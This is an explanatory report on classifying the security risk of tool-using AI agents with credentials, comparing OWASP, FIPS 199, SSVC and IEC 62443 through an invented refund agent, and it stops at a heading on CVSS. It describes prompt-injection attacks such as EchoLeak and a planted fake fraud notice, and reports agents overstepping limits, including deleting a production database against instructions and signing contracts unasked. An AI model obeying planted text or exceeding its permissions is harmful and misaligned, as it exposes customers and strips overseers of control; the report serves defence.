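# Security risk classification of AI agents that use tools and hold credentials

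## Agents, credentials and kinds of classification

An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal. It acts by calling tools, which are functions or outside services such as a database query or an email account. Most tools require a credential, a secret or token that proves the right to use the service. Security risk classification sorts agents into a few classes by the harm they could cause, so that an organisation knows which need strict controls before they go live and which can run with few. Security teams have long sorted ordinary computer systems this way, but the older schemes don't fit agents neatly because an agent chooses its own steps and text from outsiders can change its choices.

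*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance that the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with its counterparts in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Following that advice requires a way to tell low-risk agents from high-risk ones, and no single method is generally accepted. Some proposals classify agents by the impact of a failure and by exposure, meaning how easily outsiders can reach the system. Others use scored weaknesses, how much the agent does without a human deciding, how far its credentials reach, or dangerous combinations of abilities.

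### How an agent runs

NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), a notice from the US standards institute, describes an agent system as at least one generative model plus scaffolding software that equips the model with tools. Engineers often call the scaffolding a harness. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, sets out how model and harness work together in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Other agents follow the same cycle:

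1. The harness builds a prompt, one long text that holds the developer's instructions, a description of every tool on offer and the user's request.
2. The model reads the prompt and returns either a final answer or a request for a tool call, which names a tool and fills in its arguments.
3. The harness runs the tool. If the tool belongs to a protected service, the call carries a credential.
4. The harness appends the tool's output to the prompt and sends the longer text back to the model.

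Steps 2 to 4 repeat until the model returns a message instead of a tool call. Bolin notes that an agent could make hundreds of calls in one turn. A person who types one request may therefore set off a lot of work without reviewing any of it.

The model only produces text, and the harness carries out the actions. A credential therefore does not need to pass through the model. In a careful design, the harness or a separate service called a credential broker attaches it to the outgoing request. Many deployments are less careful. In *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents*, Goel (2026) describes an agent as four parts (the model, the tools, the environment in which the tools run, and the privileges available to it) and locates the danger in privileges that exceed what the task needs. In cloud deployments, the environment often holds API keys in its settings or in attached files, and any command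 the agent runs there inherits them, which Goel calls ambient authority. In a small experiment with an agent built on GPT-5.1, the unprotected agent went beyond its task and accessed secrets in the environment in all ten runs. This shows how easily the problem can occur, but not how common it is in practice, because Goel built the scenario to demonstrate it and ran it only ten times.

Tool output also enters the same text as the instructions. Codex labels the items in its prompt with roles, and Bolin gives their order of priority as system, developer, user, assistant. The labels, however, are part of the text the model reads. Training makes a model more likely to prioritize its developer's text over text from a web page, but the harness cannot force it to.

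### Credentials: lifetime, scope and owner

OAuth tokens are a common form of agent credential. OAuth is a standard that allows a user to let one service act on another without sharing a password. The user consents once, and the service receives a short-lived access token for its requests and often a refresh token for obtaining the next access token.

| Credential | Usual lifetime | Usual scope | Owner |
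|---|---|---|---|
| Static API key | Until someone revokes or replaces it | Often a whole account, or a coarse set of permissions | A company or project; no individual's name attaches to its use |
| OAuth access token | Minutes to hours | The permissions to which a user or administrator agreed | Whoever gave consent |
| OAuth refresh token | Days to months, sometimes until revocation | Yields new access tokens with the same permissions | Whoever gave consent |
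| Service account | As long as the account exists | The roles that administrators attach to it | A team, at least on paper |
| Borrowed user login | As long as the session or password lasts | Everything that the person can do | The person, whose name goes into the logs |

The longer a credential lasts, the longer it stays dangerous if it is leaked or misused. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) recommends giving agents short-lived credentials limited to a single task and a single service, rather than long-lived or shared ones. An access token that expires within the hour helps, but much less if the refresh token is stored in the same file. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners add that attackers can most easily steal and use keys that stay the same for years or that several agents share, and a thief who holds one can impersonate the agent.

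The same guidance gives two everyday examples of excessive scope: a calendar bot that can see everyone's meetings when it needs only those of the person asking, and an email assistant with write access to any inbox. In both cases, someone configuring the agent in a hurry granted the broad permission because it worked, and no attack was involved.

Ownership is the least clear-cut of the three. When an agent borrows an employee's login, the logs record the employee, and an investigator cannot easily tell who did what. Goel points out that when the agent instead runs under a powerful company-wide account, users can obtain documents through it that they have no right to open. Goel's remedy is a token that the agent holds on behalf of the user and that never exceeds the user's own permissions, though this takes more set-up and is less convenient. Credentials can also leak between agents. In *Agentic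 Security*, Sotiropoulos (2026) describes a coding assistant whose powerful GitHub token passes, during a handover, to a less privileged agent that outsiders can address. A crafted request to the second agent then deletes a private repository or makes it public. Security engineers call such an agent a confused deputy because someone who lacks authority has tricked it into using its own.

Even a well-scoped credential can let an agent go beyond its assigned task. OpenAI's guide gives the hypothetical example of an invoice agent that notices a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it so that invoicing can continue. The vendor is on the approved list and the amount is under the limit, so every technical check passes. But renewal means signing a contract, which nobody had asked the agent to do. A conventional program would have stopped at the unfamiliar case, and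 a clerk would probably have asked first.

### Prompt injection

In a prompt injection, an attacker places text in material that the agent reads, and the agent follows it as an instruction. In its reply to the NIST request, Anthropic (2026), the developer of the Claude models, called the indirect form the most relevant to agents. In this form, the attacker plants the text in a web page, a document or the output of a tool rather than talking to the agent, and the user never sees it. Anthropic wrote that the agent cannot reliably distinguish genuine tool output from instructions hidden inside it. This is because the loop puts both into one prompt as text. Each added tool makes the agent more useful but also enlarges its attack surface, meaning all the points at which an attacker can put data into the system or get data out.

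NIST uses the term agent hijacking for an injection that makes an agent take unintended, harmful actions. A hijacked agent acts for the attacker using its own legitimate access, so the attacker doesn't need to steal a password. The login took place when the organisation connected the agent to its mailbox or database. Each later request comes from the expected account with a valid credential, so the receiving service has no reason to refuse it. The Australian Signals Directorate's guidance describes a procurement case in which a company gives an agent wide access to finance systems, email and contracts. An attacker who compromises one minor tool in the agent's workflow can alter contracts and approve payments, and the audit logs look legitimate because a trusted identity performed every step.

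The best-known demonstration of injection is EchoLeak, in which researchers showed in June 2025 that a crafted email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, send internal data out of a company. The victim did not have to click on the email, because Copilot retrieved it while handling the victim's request about something else. Sotiropoulos describes a variant in which an employee asks for a summary of an email thread that contains a hidden instruction to reply with the full conversation and its earlier attachments. The assistant leaks the data using the victim's own permissions. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of 487 public records of agent failures and exploits, classifies EchoLeak as a demonstrated capability rather than realised harm because nobody documented an affected customer. That classification is right, and it also applies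 to much of the literature on injection.

Harm can also occur without an attacker. In July 2025, according to reports in the same registry, a coding agent on the Replit platform deleted a live production database during a freeze on changes, against repeated instructions. Anthropic's reply gives a less dramatic example. A user asks an agent to delete all emails from the last month and all emails from a certain person, meaning only the messages that meet both conditions, but the agent deletes everything that meets either. An injected instruction would have used the same permissions.

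### The refund agent

For example, an online shop might use an agent to handle refunds. The agent reads email from anyone who writes to the shop. It also reads customer records, sends email to any address, and issues refunds of up to 200 euros without approval.

The agent holds a long-lived token for the mailbox, a payments key and a database account. The payments key permits refunds of any size and does not enforce the shop's 200-euro limit, which is only a rule for the agent. The database account can read every customer's record, although each request concerns one customer.

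In a typical case, a customer emails to say that a kettle arrived broken. The email enters the prompt, and the model requests the order. The database tool fetches the record under the agent's account and adds it to the prompt. The model then requests a refund of 35 euros, which the payments tool submits with the key. Finally, the model requests a confirmation email and writes a short closing message, which ends the loop. The agent has used three credentials in under a minute, and no member of staff has looked at any of the steps.

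Suppose the next email is from a stranger and contains an invented complaint followed by a fake notice from the shop's fraud team. The notice asks the agent to send the names and addresses of the last five hundred customers to an outside address for checking. How often a current model would be fooled by this has to be measured. If the agent is fooled, its database account allows the lookup and its mailbox token allows it to send the message. Its payments key would also allow a refund of 4,000 euros if the notice asked for one.

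The shop is invented, but the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a similar scenario. An organisation lets an agent sort customer support tickets and look up accounts, and connects a third-party scheduling component without reviewing its privileges. An attacker compromises the component. The agent keeps relying on permissions it checked only once, at start-up, and from there the attacker moves to the neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds.

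### Three meanings of "classification"

In AI agent security, "classification" can refer to three different things: lists of threats, severity scores for individual weaknesses, and classes for deployed systems.

A severity score is a number that rates how bad a single flaw is, such as a mail connector that fails to check who is making a request. CVSS provides these scores for ordinary software, and the newer AIVSS aims to do the same for agents. Such a score covers only the flaw, and the refund agent could empty the customer database on request even if it had no known flaws.

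A risk class applies to one agent in one setting, with the tools and credentials it actually holds there, and determines which controls the agent needs. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) is a recent attempt at this kind of classification. It sorts the agents that organisations build for themselves into risk tiers.

A threat list names the ways a given type of system can go wrong. The most widely cited one for agents is the OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications. OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is a community under a nonprofit foundation, and its earlier top-ten lists became a common baseline in security programmes. It released the agentic list in December 2025 after more than a year of work, with input from over 100 contributors (OWASP, 2025). The launch announcement, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario,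 2025), links most of the entries to known incidents or exploits, including EchoLeak for the first and the Replit deletion for the last. The meanings below follow the short definitions in Microsoft's *Addressing the OWASP Top 10 Risks in Agentic AI*, and the right-hand column applies them to the shop.

| Entry | Meaning | The refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| ASI01 Agent goal hijack | Injected instructions or poisoned content redirect the agent's goals | Applies: anyone can email it |
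| ASI02 Tool misuse and exploitation | Legitimate tools serve a harmful end | Applies: refunds and outgoing email |
| ASI03 Identity and privilege abuse | Someone exploits inherited credentials or delegated trust | Applies: the key and the database account exceed the job |
| ASI04 Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities | A third-party tool, plugin or update is compromised | Depends on whose connectors the shop uses |
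| ASI05 Unexpected code execution | Code that the agent writes or calls runs where it should not | Does not apply: it has no tool for running code |
| ASI06 Memory and context poisoning | Corrupted stored context biases later actions | Applies if it keeps notes between emails |
| ASI07 Insecure inter-agent communication | An attacker forges or alters messages between agents | Does not apply: it works alone |
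| ASI08 Cascading failures | One fault spreads across agents and workflows | Applies weakly |
| ASI09 Human–agent trust exploitation | People approve unsafe actions because they trust the agent | Applies to refunds above 200 euros |
| ASI10 Rogue agents | An agent drifts into harmful behaviour beyond its purpose | Applies, as to any agent |

This exercise is useful, and it might lead a shop that had never thought about ASI03 to check its payments key. But the table cannot rank the refund agent above or below another agent. Suppose the shop also runs a drafting agent that reads the same inbox but can only save replies for a person to send. Its payments key is limited to 200 euros, and its database account opens one order at a time. Nearly every entry that applies to the refund agent also applies to the drafting agent. The two differ in how many records they can open and how much money they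 can move, but the list does not include these amounts.

Counting the entries that apply to each agent gives even worse results. ASI06, ASI07 and ASI08 would all apply in full to a group of agents that summarise public news for the shop's staff, pass messages to one another and keep a shared memory. That group could score higher than the refund agent while holding no customer data and no means of payment. Treating the numbering as an order of importance does not help either, because it would rank threats across the whole field and would not show which of two agents is riskier.

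Kumar and colleagues found this overlap when they coded their registry against the list. Of the 451 records within the list's scope, 350 received more than one code, and the average was a little over two. They use the codes as a search index, "not as a severity score", and decline to rank risks by them. Their registry also shows that public accounts of incidents lack the facts on which the refund agent and the drafting agent differ. The tools an agent could use are unknown in all 487 records, and information on the agent's authority and on whether its actions were reversible was too sparse to analyse.

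None of this is a fault in the list, whose stated goals, in Sotiropoulos's account, are to focus attention on the main risks with examples and remedies, keep up with real incidents, connect with other standards and involve practitioners. OWASP calls its older top ten for web applications "primarily an awareness document", although companies have treated it as a standard since 2003. Outside assessments judge the agentic work mostly by what it covers. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) compared 16 frameworks against 193 threats and ranked OWASP's agentic security work first. That work gave at least moderate guidance on 65.3% of the threats, but direct and specific remedies for only 14.5%. The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) finds the OWASP lists accessible and testable but deliberately narrow, with little detail on how attacks appear in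 practice. A longer and more detailed list would address both complaints but still not distinguish between the two agents.

In its request for information, NIST asked how to assess a particular agent, given that not every threat applies to every agent. Anthropic suggested considering what the agent can reach and what it can do. For example, it said that a coding assistant in a sandbox needs less protection than an agent with write access to production systems. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) reports wide agreement among respondents that established security principles still apply to agents but need adapting.

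## Classifying agents by impact, exposure and network zone

Most organisations that deploy an agent already classify their other computer systems. The easiest way to classify the agent is to use the same procedure as for the web server and the payroll database. The organisation estimates how much harm a failure would do and how easily outsiders can get at the system, and notes which part of the network it belongs to. Several government agencies recommend something close to this, although the people who designed the procedures did not have language models in mind.

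### The case for one more connected system

If a stranger obtains the addresses of five hundred of the shop's customers, the harm to those customers is the same whether the stranger persuaded an agent to send the list or exploited a bug in the website. The loss depends on the data and money involved, which the shop can estimate without knowing anything about the model. This is useful because nobody can yet predict with confidence how often a particular model will follow a planted instruction, and that rate may change with the next model update.

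An agent is also a program that runs on a server, sends requests over a network and logs in to other services, so an unpatched library or a stolen key endangers it as it would any other program. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners call AI systems "fundamentally IT systems" and want organisations to manage their security within existing frameworks, not as a separate discipline. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* adds that many organisations already apply SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security controls, and have procedures for checking whether the controls work. A new scheme for agents would start without those users or procedures. It would also leave the shop with two scales and no way to decide whether the refund agent or an ageing web server deserves attention first.

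Agents can be classified even though they are unpredictable. Companies have always given database access to employees, who also behave unpredictably, misreading instructions and falling for fraudulent emails. A company can classify its payroll system without modeling the payroll clerk's behavior. It assumes that the clerk will sometimes make mistakes and limits what the clerk's login can do.

### Impact: FIPS 199

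US federal agencies rate impact with FIPS 199, NIST's *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems* (2004), which private companies may also use. The organisation picks one of three impact levels for each kind of failure: loss of confidentiality (unauthorised disclosure), loss of integrity (unauthorised change or destruction) and loss of availability (disruption of access).

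| Level | Adverse effect | What it might look like |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Limited | The organisation performs its main functions noticeably less well; minor financial loss; minor harm to individuals |
| Moderate | Serious | It performs them much less well; significant financial loss; significant harm to individuals, short of death or life-threatening injury |
| High | Severe or catastrophic | It cannot perform one or more of them; major financial loss; death or life-threatening injury |

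The organisation rates each type of information on the system and then takes the highest rating for each kind of failure:

impact(system, failure) = the maximum of impact(type, failure) over all information types on the system

Under the high-water mark rule, a system takes the highest rating of any information it holds, separately for confidentiality, integrity and availability. In one of NIST's examples, a purchasing system holds sensitive contract information, rated moderate for confidentiality, moderate for integrity and low for availability. It also holds routine administrative information, rated low for all three. The system is therefore rated moderate, moderate and low. A companion standard, FIPS 200, then takes the highest of the three ratings as the system's overall level, and each level has a matching baseline of controls from SP 800-53.

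For the refund agent, the shop would list four types of information and rate each one.

| Information type | Confidentiality | Integrity | Availability | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer records | Moderate | Low | Low | A leak could expose every customer; the agent only reads the records |
| Refund instructions | Low | Moderate | Low | False instructions could cost the shop significant sums |
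| Correspondence | Low | Low | Low | Mostly complaints and order numbers; staff can answer by hand |
| Credentials | Moderate | Moderate | Low | They take the highest ratings of the information they protect |
| **Refund agent** | **Moderate** | **Moderate** | **Low** | Highest value in each column |

The agent is therefore a moderate-impact system. The credentials row follows a rule in a NIST footnote that password files, key-management information and similar system information need as much protection as the most sensitive user information on the system. The rule is especially useful for agents because it stops raters from treating an API key as a harmless string of characters.

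The rating for refunds is open to dispute. It should reflect the refunds that the payments key allows, because the key does not enforce the shop's 200-euro limit. A rater who trusts that limit would call a false refund a minor loss and choose low. But if the shop has small reserves, a few large refunds could even be a major loss, which would make the agent high-impact. NIST attaches no amounts to "minor", "significant" and "major", so each organisation has to set its own.

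A rater can also score an agent too low by counting only the information it stores. FIPS 199 refers to information "resident" on a system, and the shop may list its customer database as a separate system. On a literal reading, the agent then holds little more than a few emails and scores low. It makes more sense to also count the information the agent processes or transmits, as NIST's footnote on system information does.

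Even with these uncertainties, FIPS 199 can identify low-impact agents, which the OWASP list could not do. The shop's drafting agent, with its narrower access, rates low for confidentiality, integrity and availability. The group of agents that summarise public news also rates low, even though many OWASP threats apply to it.

### Exposure: the attack-surface metric and SSVC

Risk depends on likelihood as well as impact, and NIST states that organisations should combine its categories with information about threats and vulnerabilities. An agent that reads email from strangers is more likely to be exposed to an attacker than one that reads only staff memos, even if both hold the same credentials.

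The most careful attempt to measure this exposure grew out of work at Microsoft. Michael Howard listed features of Windows that attackers often used, such as open network sockets and guest accounts, gave each a weight and added up the weights. With two colleagues he applied the method to seven versions of Windows using twenty such features, and Windows Server 2003 came out with the smallest total. The weights, however, came from expert intuition. Manadhata and Wing (2011), in *A Formal Model for a System's Attack Surface*, replaced the list of features with three general kinds of resource through which data can enter or leave a system:

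- Methods are the pieces of code that receive data from outside (entry points) or send it out (exit points).
- Channels are the connections over which outsiders communicate with the system, such as a network socket.
- Untrusted data items are stored items, such as files, that both the attacker and the system can read or write.

Counting these resources would mislead, because some are far more useful to an attacker than others. Manadhata, Tan and colleagues (2007), in *An Approach to Measuring A System's Attack Surface*, therefore weight each one by its damage potential divided by the effort of using it. Damage potential depends on the privilege with which a method runs, the protocol of a channel or the type of a data item. Effort depends on the access rights that the attacker must first acquire. The result is three sums, one for each kind of resource:

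attack surface = ⟨Σ damage/effort over methods, Σ damage/effort over channels, Σ damage/effort over data items⟩

Invented scores for the refund agent show how this would work and where it could go wrong. The mail-reading tool has a damage potential of 1, because on its own it can only read the mailbox, and an effort of 1, because anyone can send an email. The database tool has a damage potential of 5 and an effort of 5, because it requires a login. Dividing damage potential by effort gives 1 for each tool, for a total of 2. But text that enters through the mail tool can steer the database tool, so the mail tool's damage potential should reflect the privileges of the whole agent. Its contribution then rises to 5/1 = 5 and the total to 6. The total reflects this risk only if the rater treats the agent as one program with one set of privileges.

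Manadhata and colleagues demonstrated the metric on two mail servers and two file-transfer servers. They checked its assumptions by surveying twenty expert system administrators and statistically analyzing two years of Microsoft security bulletins. This evidence is modest and comes entirely from conventional software. The researchers use the metric only to compare similar systems, so it could rank the refund agent against the drafting agent but not against a web server. Their damage estimates cover technical effects, such as gaining administrator rights, but not business losses, so the shop would still need a separate impact rating.

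The Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) is a decision tree for deciding how urgently to fix a flaw. It comes from CERT/CC, a vulnerability coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, and is an alternative to numerical scores such as CVSS. One of its questions concerns exposure, which SSVC's *System Exposure* defines as the accessible attack surface of the affected system or service. Exposure is "small" for a local program or a service on a highly controlled network, "controlled" for a networked service with some access restrictions or mitigations, and "open" for a service on the internet or another network where nobody can plausibly restrict access. The top value was originally "unavoidable", as Cert-IST's *SSVC* notes, and version 2.0 renamed it.

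To rate the refund agent's exposure, the shop first identifies where outsiders' data enters, which is the mailbox. It then asks who can use that route, and anyone with an email account can. Finally, it checks whether anything on the route reliably stops an attack. A spam filter blocks bulk advertising but would probably pass a polite complaint about a kettle with a false notice underneath, so the shop rates the exposure as open. A rater who looked only at the server might have chosen small, because the server accepts no incoming connections and fetches the mail itself.

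The drafting agent and the news agents are also open, so all three of the shop's deployments have the same exposure. A version of the refund agent that took requests only from logged-in staff through an internal form would have the same impact as the current one but controlled exposure, provided that staff did not paste customers' emails into the form.

SSVC also covers what an attacker gains from a flaw. CERT/CC's *What is SSVC?* combines whether an attacker can automate the whole attack with whether the target is rich in resources. An attacker could use a script to send the refund agent a thousand emails, and the agent's database account can open every customer record. The drafting agent is just as easy to email but would give an attacker much less.

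### The FDA's two tiers

The US Food and Drug Administration once combined impact and exposure in a single test. Its October 2018 draft guidance on medical device cybersecurity put a device in Tier 1, "higher cybersecurity risk", if it could connect to another product, a network or the internet and if a security incident could directly harm multiple patients. Examples included pacemakers and insulin pumps. Every other device was in Tier 2, "standard cybersecurity risk". Manufacturers had to show that Tier 1 devices followed all of the draft's design recommendations, but for Tier 2 devices they could explain why some did not apply.

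The agency dropped the tiers in a new draft in April 2022, and its final guidance of September 2023 also omits them. The 2018 draft had said that the tiers might not match the FDA's existing device classes, which would have left manufacturers with two classifications to reconcile. The later guidance instead expects security design and documentation to scale with the device's risk within the larger system. In its example, a simple, unconnected thermometer needs few security controls, but the same thermometer needs many more if it feeds a safety-critical control loop. Two tiers based on the device's properties cannot capture that difference well.

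The FDA's test would have the same problem with agents. Every agent that calls outside services meets the connection condition, so only the question about harm to many people would separate the tiers. The refund agent would be in the higher tier and the drafting agent in the lower one. If the shop later added a script that sent the drafts automatically, the drafting agent would become more dangerous without any change to the agent itself.

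### Zones and security levels: IEC 62443

The third approach classifies parts of a network instead of whole systems. IEC 62443 is a family of International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) standards for industrial control systems, such as the computers that run a chemical plant. An online shop doesn't have to follow these standards, but it can use the same method. The IEC defines a zone as a group of assets based on risk, and a conduit as the communication between zones.

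The idea builds on the Purdue model, which dates from the early 1990s and divides a factory into layers. Level 0 is the physical process, including motors and valves. Level 1 contains the controllers that drive them, level 2 contains the screens and software operators use to supervise the controllers, and level 3 contains the systems that manage production across the site. Level 4 contains business systems such as email and accounting. Traffic should pass only between neighbouring levels, through controlled points, so that a virus on an accounting computer cannot open a valve. Cisco's *IoT Security Lab* describes how the standard splits a five-level model of this kind into zones and conduits, and itemis' *IEC 62443* notes that each zone and conduit then gets a level of protection based on its risk.

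Each of the standard's four security levels corresponds to the kind of attacker the protection should withstand. The descriptions below follow Schneider Electric's *IEC 62443 Standard*.

| Level | Threat | Skills and means | Resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Casual or accidental violation | No attack skills; mistakes | An individual |
| SL2 | Ordinary cybercrime | Generic skills, simple means | Low; an isolated individual |
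| SL3 | Activists or terrorists | Skills specific to industrial systems, sophisticated attacks | Moderate; a group of hackers |
| SL4 | A nation state | Skills specific to industrial systems, sophisticated campaigns | Extensive; teams from several disciplines |

PLCnext's *Security levels* explains that a level applies to a zone or conduit, not to the whole plant. The OT Security Notes (2026), from a university course on industrial security, distinguish the target level, which comes from the risk assessment, from the level the finished system achieves. If the achieved level is below the target, the operator has a gap to close.

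IEC's *Security for industrial automation and control systems* (2020) lists the steps, which the shop could follow like this:

1. Define the system. It consists of the mailbox, the agent, the customer database, the payments service and the links between them.
2. Divide it into zones and conduits. The mailbox, the agent, the database and the payments service each get a zone. Conduits connect the agent to the other three zones, and one more connects the mailbox to the outside world.
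3. Assess the risk of each. Thieves might want the customer records, and fraudsters might want refunds.
4. Set target levels. SL2 is reasonable for the mailbox and the database, since ordinary criminals are the likely attackers. Organised fraud is a realistic threat to payments, so that zone gets SL3. The agent can give orders to the payments service, so its own zone and the conduit between them also need SL3.
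5. Document the requirements, which include a refund limit that the payments service itself enforces.

The stranger with the invented complaint fits the SL2 profile of a lone individual with simple means. If the stranger's email can produce a refund of 4,000 euros, the agent's zone does not achieve even SL2, although its target is SL3. Once the payments service enforces the 200-euro limit, the agent can do much less damage there, and the shop could reasonably lower the zone's target to SL2.

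The ladder itself fits agents less well, because it assumes that accidents are the weakest threat and that more harmful attacks take more skill. An agent with broad credentials can do great damage by mistake. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) describes a minor Australian case in which an AI assistant changed a gym's booking system to reserve classes earlier than the rules allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo the change. There was no attacker, so the event belongs at SL1, as would a similar mistake in a hospital's appointment system. FIPS 199 works better for such cases because it rates the consequence whatever the cause.

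### Who holds the view, and how far

The view has its clearest official backing in the guidance that six agencies from the Five Eyes countries issued on 1 May 2026. Mayer Brown's *Multi Agency Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Systems* (2026) calls it the first cybersecurity guidance from that alliance specifically on agentic AI. The first recommendation in the announcement by CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, is to align the management of agent risks with existing cybersecurity frameworks. The guidance itself groups the risks under five headings:

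- Privilege risks arise when an agent has more access than it needs or when an attacker takes over its identity.
- Design and configuration risks include third-party components that nobody vetted, permissions that the system checks only at start-up, and weak separation between agents' environments.
- Behaviour risks include unintended shortcuts. An agent told to maximise a system's uptime, for example, might disable security updates to avoid restarts.
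- Structural risks come from the connections among agents and tools, through which one fault can spread.
- Accountability risks arise when long chains of decisions and fragmented logs make it hard to find out which component caused an error.

Like the OWASP entries, these headings name risks rather than classes of agent, and the refund agent has at least the first three. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend never giving an agent broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. They also advise keeping agents to low-risk tasks, but give no threshold for "low-risk". If the shop takes it to mean low impact under FIPS 199, the drafting agent qualifies and the refund agent does not. The agencies come closest to a classification method when they advise classifying an agent's actions by potential impact, likelihood and reversibility. Looking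 up an order and paying out money would then fall into different categories even when the same agent does both.

The agencies firmly support using existing frameworks to manage agents, but less so to analyse them. They warn that governance mechanisms designed for people do not always work for agents. They also consider it insufficient to analyse components one by one, because risks often emerge from the interactions between them, and recommend systems engineering methods that examine the whole system.

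The organisations that answered NIST's request for information took a similar middle position. In NIST AI 800-5, published in May 2026, Riggs and colleagues report that respondents widely considered the threats to agents novel and saw security concerns as a barrier to adoption, but still thought established principles were relevant. The Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) found the same pattern on the narrower subject of identity, where the filings treated NIST's existing digital identity guidelines as the foundation but incomplete for agents. M3AAWG, an industry group that works against messaging abuse, described deployments with far too much access and too little containment, which have long been problems in ordinary software as well.

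NIST's own adaptation of SP 800-53 is behind schedule. The institute plans a series of overlays, which are selections from SP 800-53 adjusted for a particular kind of system. Its August 2025 concept paper proposed separate use cases for single agents and groups of agents. In a January outline, NIST (2026) placed both in the last planned volume and said it expected to finish the series in 2027 if resources allow. It also promised drafts of the general and predictive AI volumes by the third fiscal quarter of 2026, which ended in June. The project page, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, was last updated on 20 October 2026, when the project was renamed under an executive order. Its only overlay text is still the January outline for predictive AI, and the agent use cases remain proposals.

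The outline also shows that overlays would not sort agents into classes. NIST assumes that every AI system the series covers is moderate-impact under FIPS 199 and already has the matching control baseline, though it plans to revisit this assumption. The shop could use an overlay to choose additional controls for an agent, but not to judge whether that agent is more dangerous than another. The assumption may also conflict with the Five Eyes advice, which two US agencies co-wrote. If "low-risk" in that advice means low-impact, NIST is preparing controls for agents that those agencies would advise against deploying.

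### Text that acts as instruction

The older schemes all depend on a distinction between data and programs, which agents blur. FIPS 199 makes the distinction explicit. NIST acknowledged in a footnote that running programs also need protection and could have their own categories, but left them out "in the interest of simplification", assuming that the ratings of the information would already give a suitable worst case. The attack-surface metric rates stored data by type, and Manadhata and colleagues score a file above a registry entry because a file can contain executable code. That standard would rate a plain-text email as nearly harmless, even though a paragraph of ordinary English can make the refund agent query a database and send the result to a stranger.

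In practice, raters may underestimate exposure. Suppose the shop removes the agent's access to the mailbox and lets it read only order records. The database is internal and requires a login, so the agent's exposure looks small. But each record includes a delivery note that the customer typed at checkout. An attacker who buys a cheap item can put an instruction in the note that the agent will read when it handles the order.

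Defenders of the older schemes can reply that data has turned into instructions before. In an SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a web form, and malicious macros hide programs in office documents. The formal attack-surface model already tracks data that passes from one method to another, and it counts stored items that an attacker can write and the system later reads. The delivery note is such an item. A rater only has to score as executable any text that a model reads. Defenders of FIPS 199 can cite NIST's example of a power plant control system, where managers raised the confidentiality rating from low to moderate to reflect possible disclosure of system-level information or processing functions. An organisation could raise an agent's rating for a similar reason.

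The reply succeeds for impact, because a FIPS 199 rating depends on what the shop could lose, not on how the attacker gets in. It is only partly convincing for exposure. If all text counts as executable, almost every agent gets the maximum score for data, so the score no longer distinguishes between them. Agents still differ in who can write the text they read and what they may do after reading it. The comparison with SQL injection is also limited, because programmers learned to make the user's text inert by sending it to the database separately from the command, and no equally dependable method exists for language models. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners write that strong input controls can "partially mitigate" many common risks. A shop should therefore not lower its agent's exposure from open to controlled just because it has bought an injection filter.

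### One credential across several zones

Zones protect their contents only if traffic between them has to pass through a controlled conduit. The refund agent uses only these conduits, but a stranger can still use it to reach the payments zone. If the stranger emails it an instruction to pay, the agent may send a payment request with a valid key. A firewall between the mail and payments zones would let the request through, because it comes from the expected program in the expected format.

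In a factory, the same pattern could bypass the Purdue model. An engineer might give an assistant a token for the company's email at level 4 and a login for the supervisory software at level 2, so that it can answer questions about production. The assistant would then directly connect two levels that the model keeps apart. The network diagram may not show this connection, because it consists of two credentials in the assistant's settings.

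Defenders would say that the fault lies in how the zones were drawn, not in the method. A credential that crosses a boundary is a conduit, and IEC 62443 requires the operator to identify conduits and assess their risk. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners already recommend separate agents for different functions with strict controls on what passes between them, distinct domains for high-risk agents, and a fresh authorisation check for each request. They blame poor segmentation, among other things, for the spread of the attack in their support-ticket example. The shop could split its agent so that one part reads the email and extracts an order number and an amount, with no access to payments. An ordinary program would then check the order against the shop's rules and pay no more than 200 euros, so the stranger could not give it instructions, though a false claim about the kettle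 would still be possible.

This suits an agent with one narrow job, but it depends on a map of permissions instead of a map of the network, and permissions are harder to trace, particularly when one credential can be used to obtain another. It also works poorly for general office assistants, which people buy because they connect email, files, calendars and code. If such an assistant gets its own zone, that zone needs the highest security level required by anything the assistant can control, so most assistants end up in the same strict class. Splitting the assistant up removes much of its usefulness. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Response to CAISI RFI on Agentic Security* (2026), from an industry body of leading AI developers, acknowledges significant gaps in guidance on how agents should get access to tools and how several agents should interact securely. Until that guidance exists, an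 organisation that classifies agents by zone will have to decide for itself which credentials one agent may hold together.

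## Scoring weaknesses: CVSS and AIVSS

Impact ratings, exposure ratings and zones describe a whole agent, but engineers fix flaws one at a time. Many security teams therefore score each weakness separately and fix the worst first. OWASP's AIVSS adapts this approach to agents by adjusting a weakness's ordinary severity score for what the agent can do.

Agents have many ordinary security flaws that can be scored. Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* (2026) counts 57 security advisories for the workflow platform n8n and 22 for the coding agent Claude Code. It also describes a flaw in widely used software for MCP, a standard way of connecting agents to tools. The flaw let attackers run their own code and scored 9.6 out of 10. A company that already sets repair deadlines by score can handle such flaws without a new procedure.

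### How CVSS version 4 works

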